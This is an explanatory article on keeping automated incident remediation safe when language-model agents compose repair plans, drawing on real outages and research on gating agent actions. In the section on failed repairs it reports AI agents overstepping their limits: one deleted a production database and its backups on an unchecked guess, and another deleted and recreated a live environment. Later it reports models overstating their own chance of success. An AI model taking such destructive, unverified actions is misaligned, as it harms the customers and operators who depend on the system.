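# Keeping automated fault response safe when an AI system writes the repair plan

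## What changes when a repair is written during the incident

Automated fault response uses software to detect that a system has failed and restore it without waiting for a person. Operators of cloud services and communication networks rely on it every day, and spacecraft, power grids and industrial plants have their own versions. The actions are mostly simple, such as restarting a program, undoing a recent change, or sending traffic to another data centre. For a long time, engineers kept this safe by matching each known symptom to a response beforehand, testing the response, and letting a program trigger it. Agents built on large language models now write the response during the incident, and it may be a sequence of steps that nobody has tried before.

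### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines the standard vocabulary. A failure is the event in which a system's service stops being correct. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant, and many errors never reach a user.

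A fault in an automated system caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing provider, on 19 and 20 October 2025. Programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. AWS updates those DNS records automatically. One component writes plans that list the servers due to receive traffic, and three independent copies of a second component apply the plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race condition, a defect that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. One copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old plan over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out stale plans, then deleted that old plan just after it had gone live.

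The fault was a race condition that had been dormant until that night. The error was an empty DNS record for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region. The failure began at 11:48 PM, when programs looked up the address and could not connect. The deletion had also left the automation unable to apply any later plan, so it could not correct the record and engineers had to do it by hand.

Other services failed too because they depended on DynamoDB. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, regularly checks its physical machines, and those checks needed DynamoDB. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but customers could not start new ones. A repair to one service, like a fault in it, can affect every service that relies on it.

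### The fault-response loop

A person or program responding to a failure works through a loop. The first step is to detect the failure from telemetry, which is the logs, metrics, traces and alerts that engineers use to infer the state of a system. (A trace is the recorded path of one request through several services.) The second is diagnosis, which means finding which component is at fault and why. The responder then applies a remediation, which is any action taken to restore a failing system to acceptable service, whether or not it removes the cause. Finally, a recovery check tests whether the fault has gone. If the check fails, the loop starts again on a system that the first attempt has already changed.

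Checking whether a system has recovered is harder than it looks. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test incidents for repair agents, checks both the share of user requests that succeed and the state of the underlying system. One reason for this is metastable failure, in which a system stays broken after the trigger has gone. *SREGym* creates such a failure by giving an application a very short time limit on requests (50 milliseconds) and up to 30 retries, sending it 3,000 requests a second, and briefly straining its processors. Every request times out and is retried, and the retries alone are enough to keep the application overloaded.

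Something very similar happened in EC2. AWS had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 AM, and the subsystem that manages the physical machines began to re-register them. It had so many machines to process that registrations expired before the work finished, and each expiry added more work to the queue. New servers started to launch again only around 5:28 AM, after engineers had limited the incoming work and restarted selected hosts. A recovery check that tested only the DNS record would have passed about three hours before new servers could launch.

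### Restoring service before repairing the cause

Engineers separate mitigation, which restores service, from repair, which fixes the cause. AWS restored service that night but put off the repair. It switched off the DNS automation worldwide and planned to fix the race condition before switching it back on.

Mitigation usually comes first because users suffer for as long as the outage lasts, and finding a cause can take hours. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's handbook for reliability engineers, warns that the first impulse in a major outage may be to look for the root cause, and advises engineers to "Ignore that instinct!" It compares them to pilots, whose first duty in an emergency is to fly the aeroplane. Responders therefore act on weaker evidence. Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026), a blog post on how incident response differs from debugging, points out that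 they undo a recent change just because it coincided with the trouble, which would not be enough evidence for a permanent fix.

Some actions work against a wide range of outages without requiring a full understanding of what went wrong. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* lists rolling back a program to its previous version and draining traffic away from a broken copy. On 20 August 2026, planned fibre-optic maintenance cut network capacity between data centres in Oregon. Google's engineers first drained traffic from the congested network, then restored the capacity and let the traffic back in stages (Google Cloud, 2026).

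Figures from Microsoft suggest that engineers usually mitigate incidents without fixing code or configuration. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022) examined hundreds of severe incidents in a large cloud service, which slides on the study, *how to fight production incidents* (2023), identify as Microsoft Teams. According to the slides, bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the incidents, but engineers mitigated nearly 80% of all the incidents without fixing either. Rollback was the most common remedy, at 22.4%.

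Diagnosis still matters because a mitigation has to target the actual fault. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) describes a DNS fault between a shopping-cart service and one of its dependencies. The diagnosis points to the cart service, but restarting that service doesn't fix the DNS fault.

### How an agent changes a live system

Cloud operators distinguish the data plane, which handles users' requests, from the control plane, which holds the settings that govern the data plane. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, describes a platform whose control plane covers traffic routing, load balancing and how each program is deployed. Most repairs go through the control plane, so one short command can change the service for a very large number of people.

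Kubernetes is the most common platform for managing such systems. An engineer declares a desired state, such as three running copies of a payment service, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the real system until it matches. Engineers and agents inspect and change that state with kubectl, a command-line tool.

In this setting, a language-model agent is a language model that reads telemetry and issues commands through tools. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) calls systems "agentic" if they track state across steps, select tools or actions, and carry out multi-step plans, possibly with human approval at some steps. The agents in SREGym get metrics, logs, traces and kubectl. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a system of cooperating agents in which those responsible for detection and diagnosis have read-only access.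 A separate mitigation agent drafts a high-level plan, breaks it into concrete actions, and runs them as commands that change the system.

### From a table of responses to a composed plan

The older method of automated repair is based on runbooks, which are written or scripted procedures for handling known kinds of fault. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes runbooks as linking known symptoms to diagnostic steps and proven fixes. When a program detects a known symptom, it triggers the matching tested response, a remediation that engineers wrote and tested in advance. For example, it restarts a process that has stopped answering. The program only has to decide whether the symptom is present.

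A generated plan is a sequence of remediation actions that a language model composes during the incident. The individual steps may all be familiar, but the combination is new and may never occur again. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* notes that current agents discard their working context after each incident and start the next one without it, so a plan that succeeds once does not become a tested response unless somebody turns it into one.

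Testing every action separately would not be enough, even where a team has time to do it. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) define 12 types of remediation action and run their experiments on Train Ticket, a test application made of 41 small services. If each type could apply to each service, there would be 12 × 41 = 492 single actions. Dai and colleagues allow an action 60 seconds to bring the metrics back to normal, so a team could try all 492 in a little over eight hours.

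There are 492 × 492 × 492, or about 119 million, possible three-step plans if steps can repeat. Running them all on one copy of the system, at a minute each, would take about 226 years. These figures are upper bounds, because only four to six of the action types apply to any given kind of fault. That reduces the total to between 4 and 15 million plans, and a competent model would never propose most of those. But nobody can say beforehand which ones it will propose, and plans can be much longer than three steps, since STRATUS permits up to 20 commands in one attempt.

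The count also allows only one result per sequence, but the result depends on the state of the system at the time. Restarting one of two copies of a service is harmless when the other is running, but causes an outage if an earlier step has just removed the other copy, even though both actions passed their own tests. Dai and colleagues mention a restart that corrupts work in progress on a service that holds data, and a rollback of a healthy copy that cuts capacity just as demand rises.

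During a Google outage in June 2025, the same repair had different effects in different regions. A policy update with blank fields had crashed Service Control, a component that checks quotas, in every region. The faulty code had been in place for two weeks, but the region-by-region rollout never exercised it, according to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025). Engineers sent the same emergency switch to every region, and the smaller ones began to recover. In some of the larger regions, the restarting tasks all accessed a shared database table at once and overloaded it, according to the copy of the report posted by Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer. The restart would have passed a test in a small region. A repair therefore needs to be tested as a sequence of steps in a particular system state, and there are far more states than anyone could list.

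### Why operators want generated plans anyway

The table can't supply a repair for an incident that has no row. *Incident Memory* (2026) measured how often this happens by extracting 39 standard procedures from the records of an IT service desk with 24,918 incidents, then comparing them with incidents held back from the extraction. The procedures matched 75.1% of the held-back incidents exactly and another 9.2% in part. Most of the remaining 15.7% were rare kinds. An exact match means only that the responders had taken the same steps in the same order, not that the steps would have worked, so the true coverage could well be lower.

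Having a row is not always enough either. *FixItFlow* (2026) reports that engineers' troubleshooting guides are often incomplete or contain outdated commands, and are often insufficient in severe incidents. The EC2 collapse was such an incident, and AWS concedes that it had "no established operational recovery procedure" for it. The engineers tried several mitigations, watched the results, and settled on a combination that worked, which is roughly what an agent would have to do.

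People can write a repair plan during an incident, but they are slow and there are not many of them. Bilal and colleagues observe that the telemetry, tickets and configuration behind a modern service have grown faster than the teams that look after it. Ranganathan and colleagues measured the delay in 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that serves language models. Monitoring caught 74% of the incidents automatically. People then mitigated most of them by hand, and the monthly median time to mitigation was between six and eight hours. In May, a quarter of the incidents took about 49 hours or longer. In 48% of all cases the right response was to do nothing, but someone still had to confirm that.

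An agent would not remove all of that delay. More than a quarter of the incidents needed a change to code or configuration, and some of the others had to wait for spare computing capacity. A model's plan is also less dependable than a good row in the table. Dai and colleagues note that rule-based remediation is reliable but covers little, and that language models extend the coverage. This wider coverage seems to be the main argument for generated plans. They are worth having when the alternative is an outage that lasts until an engineer who understands the system is awake and free, provided the plan does not leave the system worse off than waiting would have.

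### A running example

Take an invented case. An online shop has a checkout page that calls a payment service, and the payment service reads from and writes to a payment database. An engineer changes the payment service's configuration. A few minutes later payment requests start to time out, and customers can no longer pay. The shop has no tested response for this symptom. Its agent reads the alerts, the logs and the list of recent changes, and proposes three possible remediations:

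- (A) revert the configuration change;
- (B) restart the payment database;
- (C) delete the database's storage and create it again.

The agent has kubectl, and unless something stops it, it can begin any of the three within seconds.

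## How tested responses are kept safe, and how they still fail

The shop's agent can still act on its live database without any checks or limits. Systems that run tested responses have these safeguards, and Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, has described its own in unusual detail. Facebook introduced its auto-remediation system, FBAR, in 2011 to take broken servers out of production and request repairs without waiting for an engineer.

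### From alert to repair at Facebook

FBAR grew out of scripts that one engineer wrote because there were too many small, repetitive outages to handle by hand. The engineer's account, written for Facebook, uses the example of a web server with a failed hard drive, and later descriptions add details.

MachineChecker, a program that runs periodically on each server, detects faults and raises alerts in a central system. FBAR picks up each alert and reruns MachineChecker to confirm the failure. A configuration file links each type of alert to an action, and the teams that use FBAR write those actions in Python, according to Meta (2021). Before running an action, FBAR checks that nobody has blocked automatic action on that type of alert and that another repair would stay within the rate limit, which caps how many servers can be under repair at once so that enough remain to carry the traffic.

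For the failed drive, the action takes the server out of production and flags it for a new part. A technician swaps the drive, and FBAR checks the server again before returning it to service. If FBAR can't restore a server, it passes the case to Cyborg, a tool for deeper changes such as upgrading firmware or reinstalling the operating system. When the fault needs hands-on work, Facebook's system opens a ticket for a technician.

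According to a talk cited in InfoQ's *Large-Scale Infrastructure Hardware Availability at Facebook* (2020), 94% of alarms were cleared without human intervention. But an alarm can clear while the fault remains. Some hardware faults appear only under heavy load, so MachineChecker may pass a faulty server once the load has dropped. Facebook's engineers suggested putting artificial load on the processor, memory and network during the check.

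The share of failures that automated repair fixes also depends on the equipment. In April 2018, Facebook's automated network repair software fixed 99.7% of failures in the switches that serve single racks, but only 75% in core network devices. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) attributes the gap to core devices that run other vendors' software, which is incompatible with the automated repairs.

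Meta seems to have last described FBAR publicly in detail in December 2021. By then FBAR served hundreds of internal customers and ran each one's code in isolation. For hardware repairs, Meta had replaced a fixed series of steps, which had become hard to change, with a platform called RepairBrain. RepairBrain either applies an operator's rule or uses a machine-learning model to predict which action is most likely to work. As Meta describes it, the model selects an action rather than writing a plan.

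Less is public about the years since. Mitra (2026), in *Teaching AI to Fight Fires*, mentions that Meta had "self-healing systems" running in December 2024, without naming FBAR. *DrP* (2025) describes another Meta platform. An alert starts an investigation procedure that engineers have written as code, and the result can trigger an automatic action.

Operators of new AI hardware use fixed repair steps too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such steps for clusters with thousands of graphics processors. An unhealthy machine is rebooted, power-cycled or handed to the vendor, depending on the fault. It must then pass a stress test of at least two hours before it takes work again.

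### Which safety properties a generated plan keeps

Seven properties make a tested response safe: a narrow trigger, stated preconditions, a known effect, a test before deployment, a rate limit, a stop condition and an owner. A repair plan written by an AI system has only some of them.

When an AI agent writes the repair plan, the response loses its narrow trigger almost by definition. AWS's *Automatically repair nodes in EKS clusters* describes such triggers for Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. If the kernel of a node (one server in the cluster) reports a fault for 30 minutes, the service replaces the node. It acts on a faulty graphics processor after 10 minutes. For low disk space, the listed action is "None". An agent is most useful for symptoms that no such rule covers, so it must start from a much looser signal. Operators can restrict which alerts start the agent, but the alert no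 longer determines the action.

A repair plan written by an AI system is also not tested before deployment, so the effect of the whole plan is unknown, although the effect of each step may still be known.

Preconditions hold up better when an AI writes the plan, because they belong to individual actions and a program can check them no matter who proposed the action. Cluster API, a Kubernetes project for managing the machines in a cluster, checks several before it replaces a machine in the control plane. A running cluster must have at least two such machines, the previous replacement must be complete, and the removal must leave a working majority in etcd, the database that stores the cluster's state. These rules apply only to repairs that go through Cluster API's own repair program. Cluster API's *Configure a MachineHealthCheck* describes a fault that prevents some of the checks from running,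 and recommends that users then delete the machine by hand. An agent with kubectl could delete a machine the same way at any time. No one has stated preconditions for the plan as a whole, either.

When automated maintenance on a group of servers fails at Facebook, the system notifies the service's owner, who must confirm that the servers are safely out of use before the work continues. That owner's team may well have written the automation. A repair plan generated by an AI agent can also have an owner, but that owner first sees the plan during the incident and so knows less about it.

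Rate limits and stop conditions still work almost unchanged when an AI writes the repair plan, because they count servers or failures and don't depend on the reasoning behind a repair. They must be outside the agent, in the software that carries out its commands. In *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, Perot and Schulman draw on Google's experience with conventional automation to argue for this placement, on the grounds that safeguarding the automation is easier than fixing everything that uses it. In one of their cases, an engineer tried to send a single rack of machines for disk erasure, but a bug in the query selected every machine in Google's content delivery network, which keeps copies of data close to users. Users' queries slowed, the internal network became congested, and the cleanup took two days.

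A limit on the number of servers does not block every dangerous repair. In the shop, option C deletes one storage volume belonging to one database, so a rule that permits only one repair at a time would allow it.

### What a rate limit buys

Suppose a faulty detector flags 400 healthy servers in a fleet of 1,000. Without a limit, the automation takes all 400 out of service at once, leaving 600. If the site needs 700 servers to carry its peak traffic, the repair itself causes an outage. With a cap of 2% under repair at any time, the automation takes out 20 servers and the other 980 keep working.

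The cap limits how many servers a bad repair can affect at once, but not how many it affects in total. If each repair takes half an hour, the automation gets through 40 servers an hour and all 400 in ten hours. That hardly matters if the repair is a reboot, but if it erases the disk, someone has to notice early and stop it.

A stop condition deals with this by halting repairs when there are many alarms, since that suggests the alarms, or at least the repair, are wrong. *Disruption* documents such a rule in Karpenter, a program that adds, removes and repairs Kubernetes servers. If more than 20% of the servers in a pool report a fault, Karpenter stops repairing that pool, because the cause is probably shared and replacing servers would not fix it. In the example, it would stop before repairing any of the 400. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% would stay under the threshold, and then only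 the cap would help. AWS therefore lets customers with managed groups of servers set the threshold and the cap separately.

Choosing the threshold takes some care. The sample configuration for Cluster API permits repair while no more than 40% of machines are unhealthy, so with 1,000 machines it would proceed with 400 unhealthy and stop at 401. Alibaba Cloud's Kubernetes service has a stricter rule based on outcomes. It repairs the servers in a pool one by one and stops if one fails to recover. The drawback of all these rules is that they also leave servers with real faults unrepaired.

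Finally, the limit has to count every repair that draws on the same capacity. Facebook learned this when it moved from repairing single servers to maintaining whole racks. Running many single-server procedures in parallel caused a race condition in which each procedure found a replacement server, but together they left the service short of capacity. Facebook added a check that covers the full list of affected servers and blocks the work from starting if too few would remain. Meta (2024) describes a later system, OpsPlanner, which puts overlapping operations in order and handles a million of them a day.

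### Facebook, September 2010

On 23 September 2010, a year before FBAR, a different piece of automation left Facebook down or unreachable for many users for about two and a half hours. It was the site's worst outage in more than four years.

Facebook's programs read configuration values from a cache, a fast temporary store, while a persistent store held the master copies. If a program found an invalid value in the cache, it fetched a fresh one from the persistent store. This worked well when only the cache was wrong. In the incident Facebook (2010) described, engineers changed a master copy to a value that the programs interpreted as invalid. Every program that read the value tried to replace it by querying a cluster of databases, and hundreds of thousands of queries a second overwhelmed the cluster.

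The programs also treated a database error as an invalid value. When a query failed, they deleted the cached entry, which led to more queries. A failed repair therefore triggered further repairs, and the overload continued after engineers had corrected the original value. This is a metastable failure like the retry storm in SREGym, except that the extra load came from the repair mechanism.

To break the loop, Facebook had to stop all traffic to the databases, which meant turning off the site. Once the databases had recovered, it let users back gradually. It also switched off the correction system while it looked for a better design.

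The action would have passed a test with one damaged cache entry, because one program would have sent one query and received a good value. It failed in production because the master copy was bad and every program acted at the same moment. The trigger was too broad. An apparently invalid value could come from a damaged cache, a bad master copy or an overloaded database, and only a damaged cache called for another query. A cap on the total rate of correction queries would probably have kept the databases running, but it would not have fixed the bad value.

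### AWS, October 2025

The DNS automation behind the AWS outage had much more protection. One of its jobs was to respond correctly to hardware failures. The three copies of the component that applies DNS plans, called Enactors, ran in separate groups of data centres so that losing one would not stop the updates. Each Enactor changed a record in a single transaction, so two Enactors could not leave a mixture of their plans in it. Before starting, each Enactor also checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

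It made that check only once, at the start, and then worked through a list of endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach the service. Normally this took little time. On the night of the outage, one Enactor had to retry several updates, and meanwhile another applied a much newer plan to every endpoint. When the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint, its check was out of date, so it overwrote the newer plan.

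The clean-up then deleted the live plan because it removes plans much older than the one just applied. That rule is sensible, and it is safe as long as none of those plans is in use. The deletion blocked all three Enactors from applying a new plan, so having more than one did not help.

Each rule was reasonable under normal timing, but together they caused the damage. Repeating the age check as part of each write would have stopped the old plan. AWS said it would fix the race condition and add protections against applying incorrect plans. An agent is exposed to the same problem, perhaps more so, because it reads a system's state, spends time writing a plan and then acts on what it read. If the shop's agent decides that restarting the payment database is safe because a standby copy is healthy, it needs to check the standby again just before the restart.

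Later that morning, a false trigger caused a separate round of failures. EC2 was launching virtual servers again, but a backlog delayed the network settings that new ones needed. AWS's network load balancers, which spread incoming connections across servers, rely on a health-check system that removes unhealthy machines from service. That system was bringing new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. Some checks alternated between failing and passing even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy, so the automation kept removing capacity and putting it back.

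The constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which removed some load balancers' capacity in a whole group of data centres. Customers saw connection errors wherever the remaining capacity was too small for the traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 engineers disabled the automatic failover, all the healthy capacity returned, and the extra connection errors stopped. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during such a failover. FBAR had a similar rate limit years earlier.

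Other automatic repairs made matters worse because they relied on EC2 to supply new servers. After health checks failed, automation terminated servers behind Lambda, the service that runs customers' code on demand. This left parts of Lambda short of capacity while launches were still impaired. Redshift, a database service for analysing large amounts of data, replaces the servers beneath a cluster when their credentials expire. The replacements it started stalled, and the affected clusters were unavailable until they finished. AWS restored the last cluster at 4:05 AM the next day.

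### What the tests leave out

These failures all came from routine actions. Fetching a fresh value, deleting an old plan and removing a server that fails its health check all work in the conditions their designers foresaw. Validation covers the action in those conditions, but it doesn't establish that the trigger will be true when it fires. It also usually runs the response without the other automatic systems that will be acting on the same servers.

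Operators' behaviour during large outages suggests they know this. Facebook turned off its correction system, and AWS turned off both its DNS automation and its load-balancer failover. In December 2024 a configuration change at Meta caused routing errors in every region. Rolling the change back did not help, because the routing was already inconsistent, and Mitra writes that Meta disabled its self-healing systems to prevent further damage. An agent also needs an off switch that works when much of the network is down.

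Other automation keeps running even if the agent is switched off or its actions are tested one at a time. Suppose a separate program re-applies the shop's configuration from a central file every ten minutes. The agent chooses option A and reverts the change, payments recover, and the recovery check passes. A few minutes later, the program puts the faulty setting back.

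## Deciding whether to act at all

Before the shop's agent picks one of its three remediations, it must decide whether to act at all. If the shop had a tested response for this symptom and the response's preconditions held, the agent should use it. The shop has none, so the agent has four options: run a generated plan, gather more evidence, escalate the incident to a person, or do nothing.

Doing nothing is often the right choice, but an agent whose only task is to pick a repair cannot choose it. It was the right choice in almost half of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues examined, and it would have been better for AWS than its automatic load-balancer failover.

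Few systems yet make this decision on their own. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two, STRATUS and Nissist, could change a service without a new human decision. Nissist runs the actions its existing tools support and passes everything else to the on-call engineers, which amounts to "tested response or escalate".

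Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a network-repair system that a major cloud provider has deployed and that the audit didn't cover. The system first checks whether an incident is a kind it can resolve alone, then looks for a playbook whose preconditions hold. It escalates if its confidence is low or if the incident looks statistically unlike earlier ones. Malik reports that in fewer than 5% of cases, the system acted when no action was needed. That figure excludes wrong actions taken on real faults, and Malik doesn't say what counts as a case.

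### Why a failed repair can cost more than waiting

A failed repair by an agent makes an incident harder to resolve. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that agents will fix many incidents and then make a complex one worse. The engineers who join at that point have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has changed, possibly while it is still making changes.

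Two recent accidents show how much extra damage an attempted repair can do, although neither began as an outage. In one, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes rental-management software, caused a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The agent had found a minor credential mismatch in staging, the copy of the system that engineers use for testing, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which destroyed the live database. In a message quoted in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, though a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

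The other accident happened at AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times, as relayed by The Standard, reported that engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. Amazon called the event brief and blamed misconfigured access controls. Fortune (2026) adds that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon's explanation is compatible with the Financial Times report, since the tool picked a destructive action and the access controls allowed it.

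### The success probability at which acting pays

A short calculation shows when the shop's agent should take the risk. Measure cost in minutes without payments. Suppose that an engineer, if called now, would restore payments in 40 minutes, and that a successful repair by the agent takes 5. If the agent's repair fails, the outage lasts F minutes in total, including the time the engineer needs to undo the damage. With a success probability of p, acting gives an expected outage of 5p + F(1 − p) minutes. That is less than 40 when

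p > (F − 40) / (F − 5).

A failed revert of the configuration change (option A) does little harm, so let F be 50 minutes. Acting is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 22%. A failed database restart (option B) might stretch the outage to 150 minutes, which raises the threshold to 76%. If deleting the storage (option C) fails and causes a 30-hour outage, as at PocketOS, the threshold is 98%. Even that is too low for option C, because a deletion that fixes the fault still destroys any payment records without a backup.

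The threshold also depends on how soon an engineer is available. If the engineer needs another 80 minutes to get to a computer, waiting for them and recovering from a failed restart both take 80 minutes longer, and the threshold for the restart drops from 76% to 49%.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the same reasoning to an email assistant that guessed when a user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz also let the assistant ask the user, which typically produces two thresholds. The assistant does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. A repair agent can ask too, but the answer may take much longer to arrive than a click on a dialog box.

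Gathering more evidence can be better than either acting or waiting. *AquaMend* (2026), a recovery method for embodied agents such as robots, makes another observation only if the expected loss it avoids exceeds the loss from making it. The method assumes that these losses are known, which they rarely are in an outage, but the rule still applies. Suppose the restart has a 70% chance of working, and a two-minute check would show for certain whether it will. Without the check, the agent should wait for the engineer, which takes 40 minutes. With the check, it can restart only if the restart will work, and the expected outage is 2 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17.5 minutes. The same check before a revert with the same 70% chance would save only one minute, because a failed revert does little harm. No real check is perfect, and the agent should skip any check that could not change its decision, since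 it would only add delay.

Most of this evidence is safe to collect. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu) describes an AWS team that runs its investigator on Kiro, the tool from the December accident, but gives it read-only access to AWS accounts by default. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. In a typical month, it ran about 250 investigations, which took a median of 13.6 minutes. That is a long time if customers can't pay, but the agent can page an engineer immediately and keep reading while the engineer logs in. If the problem then goes away, the only harm is that the engineer lost some sleep.

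### Where the probability comes from

Models asked to estimate p usually give a figure that is far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and asked the same models how likely the finished work was to be correct. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, while GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%. If the shop's agent were as overconfident as Gemini, its estimate of 77% would just exceed the 76% threshold for restarting the database. With a true chance of 22%, restarting would lead to an expected outage of about 118 minutes, almost three times as long as if the agent waited.

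With enough past results, engineers can correct for a model's general overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical adjustment cut the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's estimated and actual success rates from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment doesn't help distinguish successes from failures. Given one of each, the model rated the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stronger models succeed more often, which by itself narrows the gap, but a repair agent still has to recognise which plans will fail.

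Asking several models doesn't solve this either. When all three models judged the tasks before any work began, they agreed on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Somarouthu's team puts ambiguous questions to models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. That seems sound, as long as nobody treats agreement as permission to act.

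Training can improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model's confidence at each step to predict whether the whole task would succeed, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The tasks took place in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household where a model can fail thousands of times without doing harm, whereas a company has far fewer outages to learn from.

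Incidents are also hard to judge because early evidence is limited. In one case from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of diagnosis from written incident reports, a model blamed failed file uploads on a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem, when the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), which draws on reliability work at Anthropic, finds that models are excellent at reading logs but still confuse correlation with causation. The shop's agent could easily make that mistake, because its only evidence so far that the configuration change caused the timeouts is that they began a few minutes later.

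### Repair as a constrained decision

Dai and colleagues take the probability from the recorded outcomes of earlier repairs. Their system receives candidate actions from a runbook or another model, and chooses between executing one, escalating, waiting for more evidence and deliberately doing nothing. They describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choices that seeks the highest reward while keeping a separate cost under a limit:

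maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε.

Here s is the state of the incident at step t, including the diagnosis and how busy the on-call engineers are, and a is the chosen action. The reward r is 1 if the action resolves the incident, 0 for a partial fix or an escalation, and negative if the action fails or makes things worse. The cost c is 1 for a false remediation, meaning an executed action that fails or worsens the incident, and 0 otherwise. The factor γ gives later steps less weight, and E denotes the average over many incidents. The operator sets ε, the budget for false remediation. The budget is meant to stop the system from making up for more failures by resolving more incidents, which it could do if failures only reduced the reward.

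An average can still hide one disastrous action, so the system also checks three risks for every candidate before it acts.

An action's blast radius is its average predicted effect across all services, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system calculates it by spreading the action's influence through a map of service dependencies. Dai and colleagues fitted this calculation to records of which services showed abnormal delays, errors or load within 60 seconds of an action, so it misses slower damage. Simulating the action is another way to estimate blast radius.

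Reversibility is the predicted probability that rolling back an action would succeed within a time limit, and irreversibility is 1 minus that probability. The system learns to estimate reversibility from past rollbacks, and slow rollbacks lower the estimate.

The last risk is disagreement among five outcome predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the records. Each predictor gives probabilities for a full fix, a partial fix and a false remediation. The system measures how far the five sets of probabilities lie from their average. A wide spread suggests that the records contain few cases like this one.

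Dai and colleagues illustrate the need for separate limits with two actions that a ranking by success alone would treat as equal, because both have a 70% expected chance of success. Restarting a database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing a cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

Each of the three risks needs its own limit, so that exceeding any one limit is enough to reject an action. If the risks were combined into one score, a low value for one could cancel out a high value for another. Suppose the shop's option C scored 0.05 for blast radius, 0.95 for irreversibility and 0.10 for disagreement. Its average would be 0.37, lower than that of an action scoring 0.40 on all three, even though option C is the one that nobody could undo.

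In one test incident, a network fault cut off a payment service. The runbook called for restarting a component that holds data, which risked corrupting payments in progress and affecting six other services. The system estimated the restart's irreversibility at 0.59, above the limit of 0.55 for that situation, so it rejected the restart. It drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds. The margin was only 0.04, so a slightly lower estimate would have allowed the restart.

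Among the actions that pass all three limits, the system picks the one with the best score, which is based mostly on the results of the eight most similar past incidents. The system executes that action only if its value exceeds the estimated benefit of escalating. This benefit rises with the importance of the service and falls as the on-call engineers get busier. Escalating does little good if nobody is free to take over, but engineers are probably busiest during large outages, when a wrong repair can do the most harm.

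### What the experiment found

Dai and colleagues injected 11 types of fault into the 41-service Train Ticket application. They ran each action on an isolated copy and then reset it, which gave 8,320 decision records from 1,664 incidents. They used 70% of the records for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, and set the budget ε to 0.10.

| Method | Resolved | False remediation | Escalated |
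|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a gate | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Full method without risk limits | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
| Full method with one combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The language model did worse than the runbook on both measures, at least for faults the runbook covered. The full method cut false remediation by 39% compared with the runbook, but it handed more than a third of its decisions to people.

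The headline figures are hard to interpret because "resolved" includes incidents that people fixed after the method escalated them. If people fixed every escalated incident, the method itself resolved 42.1% of all incidents, or about two-thirds of those it did not escalate. The runbook resolved 76.1% with no help.

The false remediation rate has a similar problem, because Dai and colleagues don't state its denominator. If the denominator is all decisions, the 11.2% falls entirely within the 63.5% that the method did not escalate. The method then fails on about 17.6% of the decisions it acts on, hardly better than the runbook's 18.3%, and most of the gain comes from acting less often. If the denominator is only executed actions, the method's actions were much safer than the runbook's.

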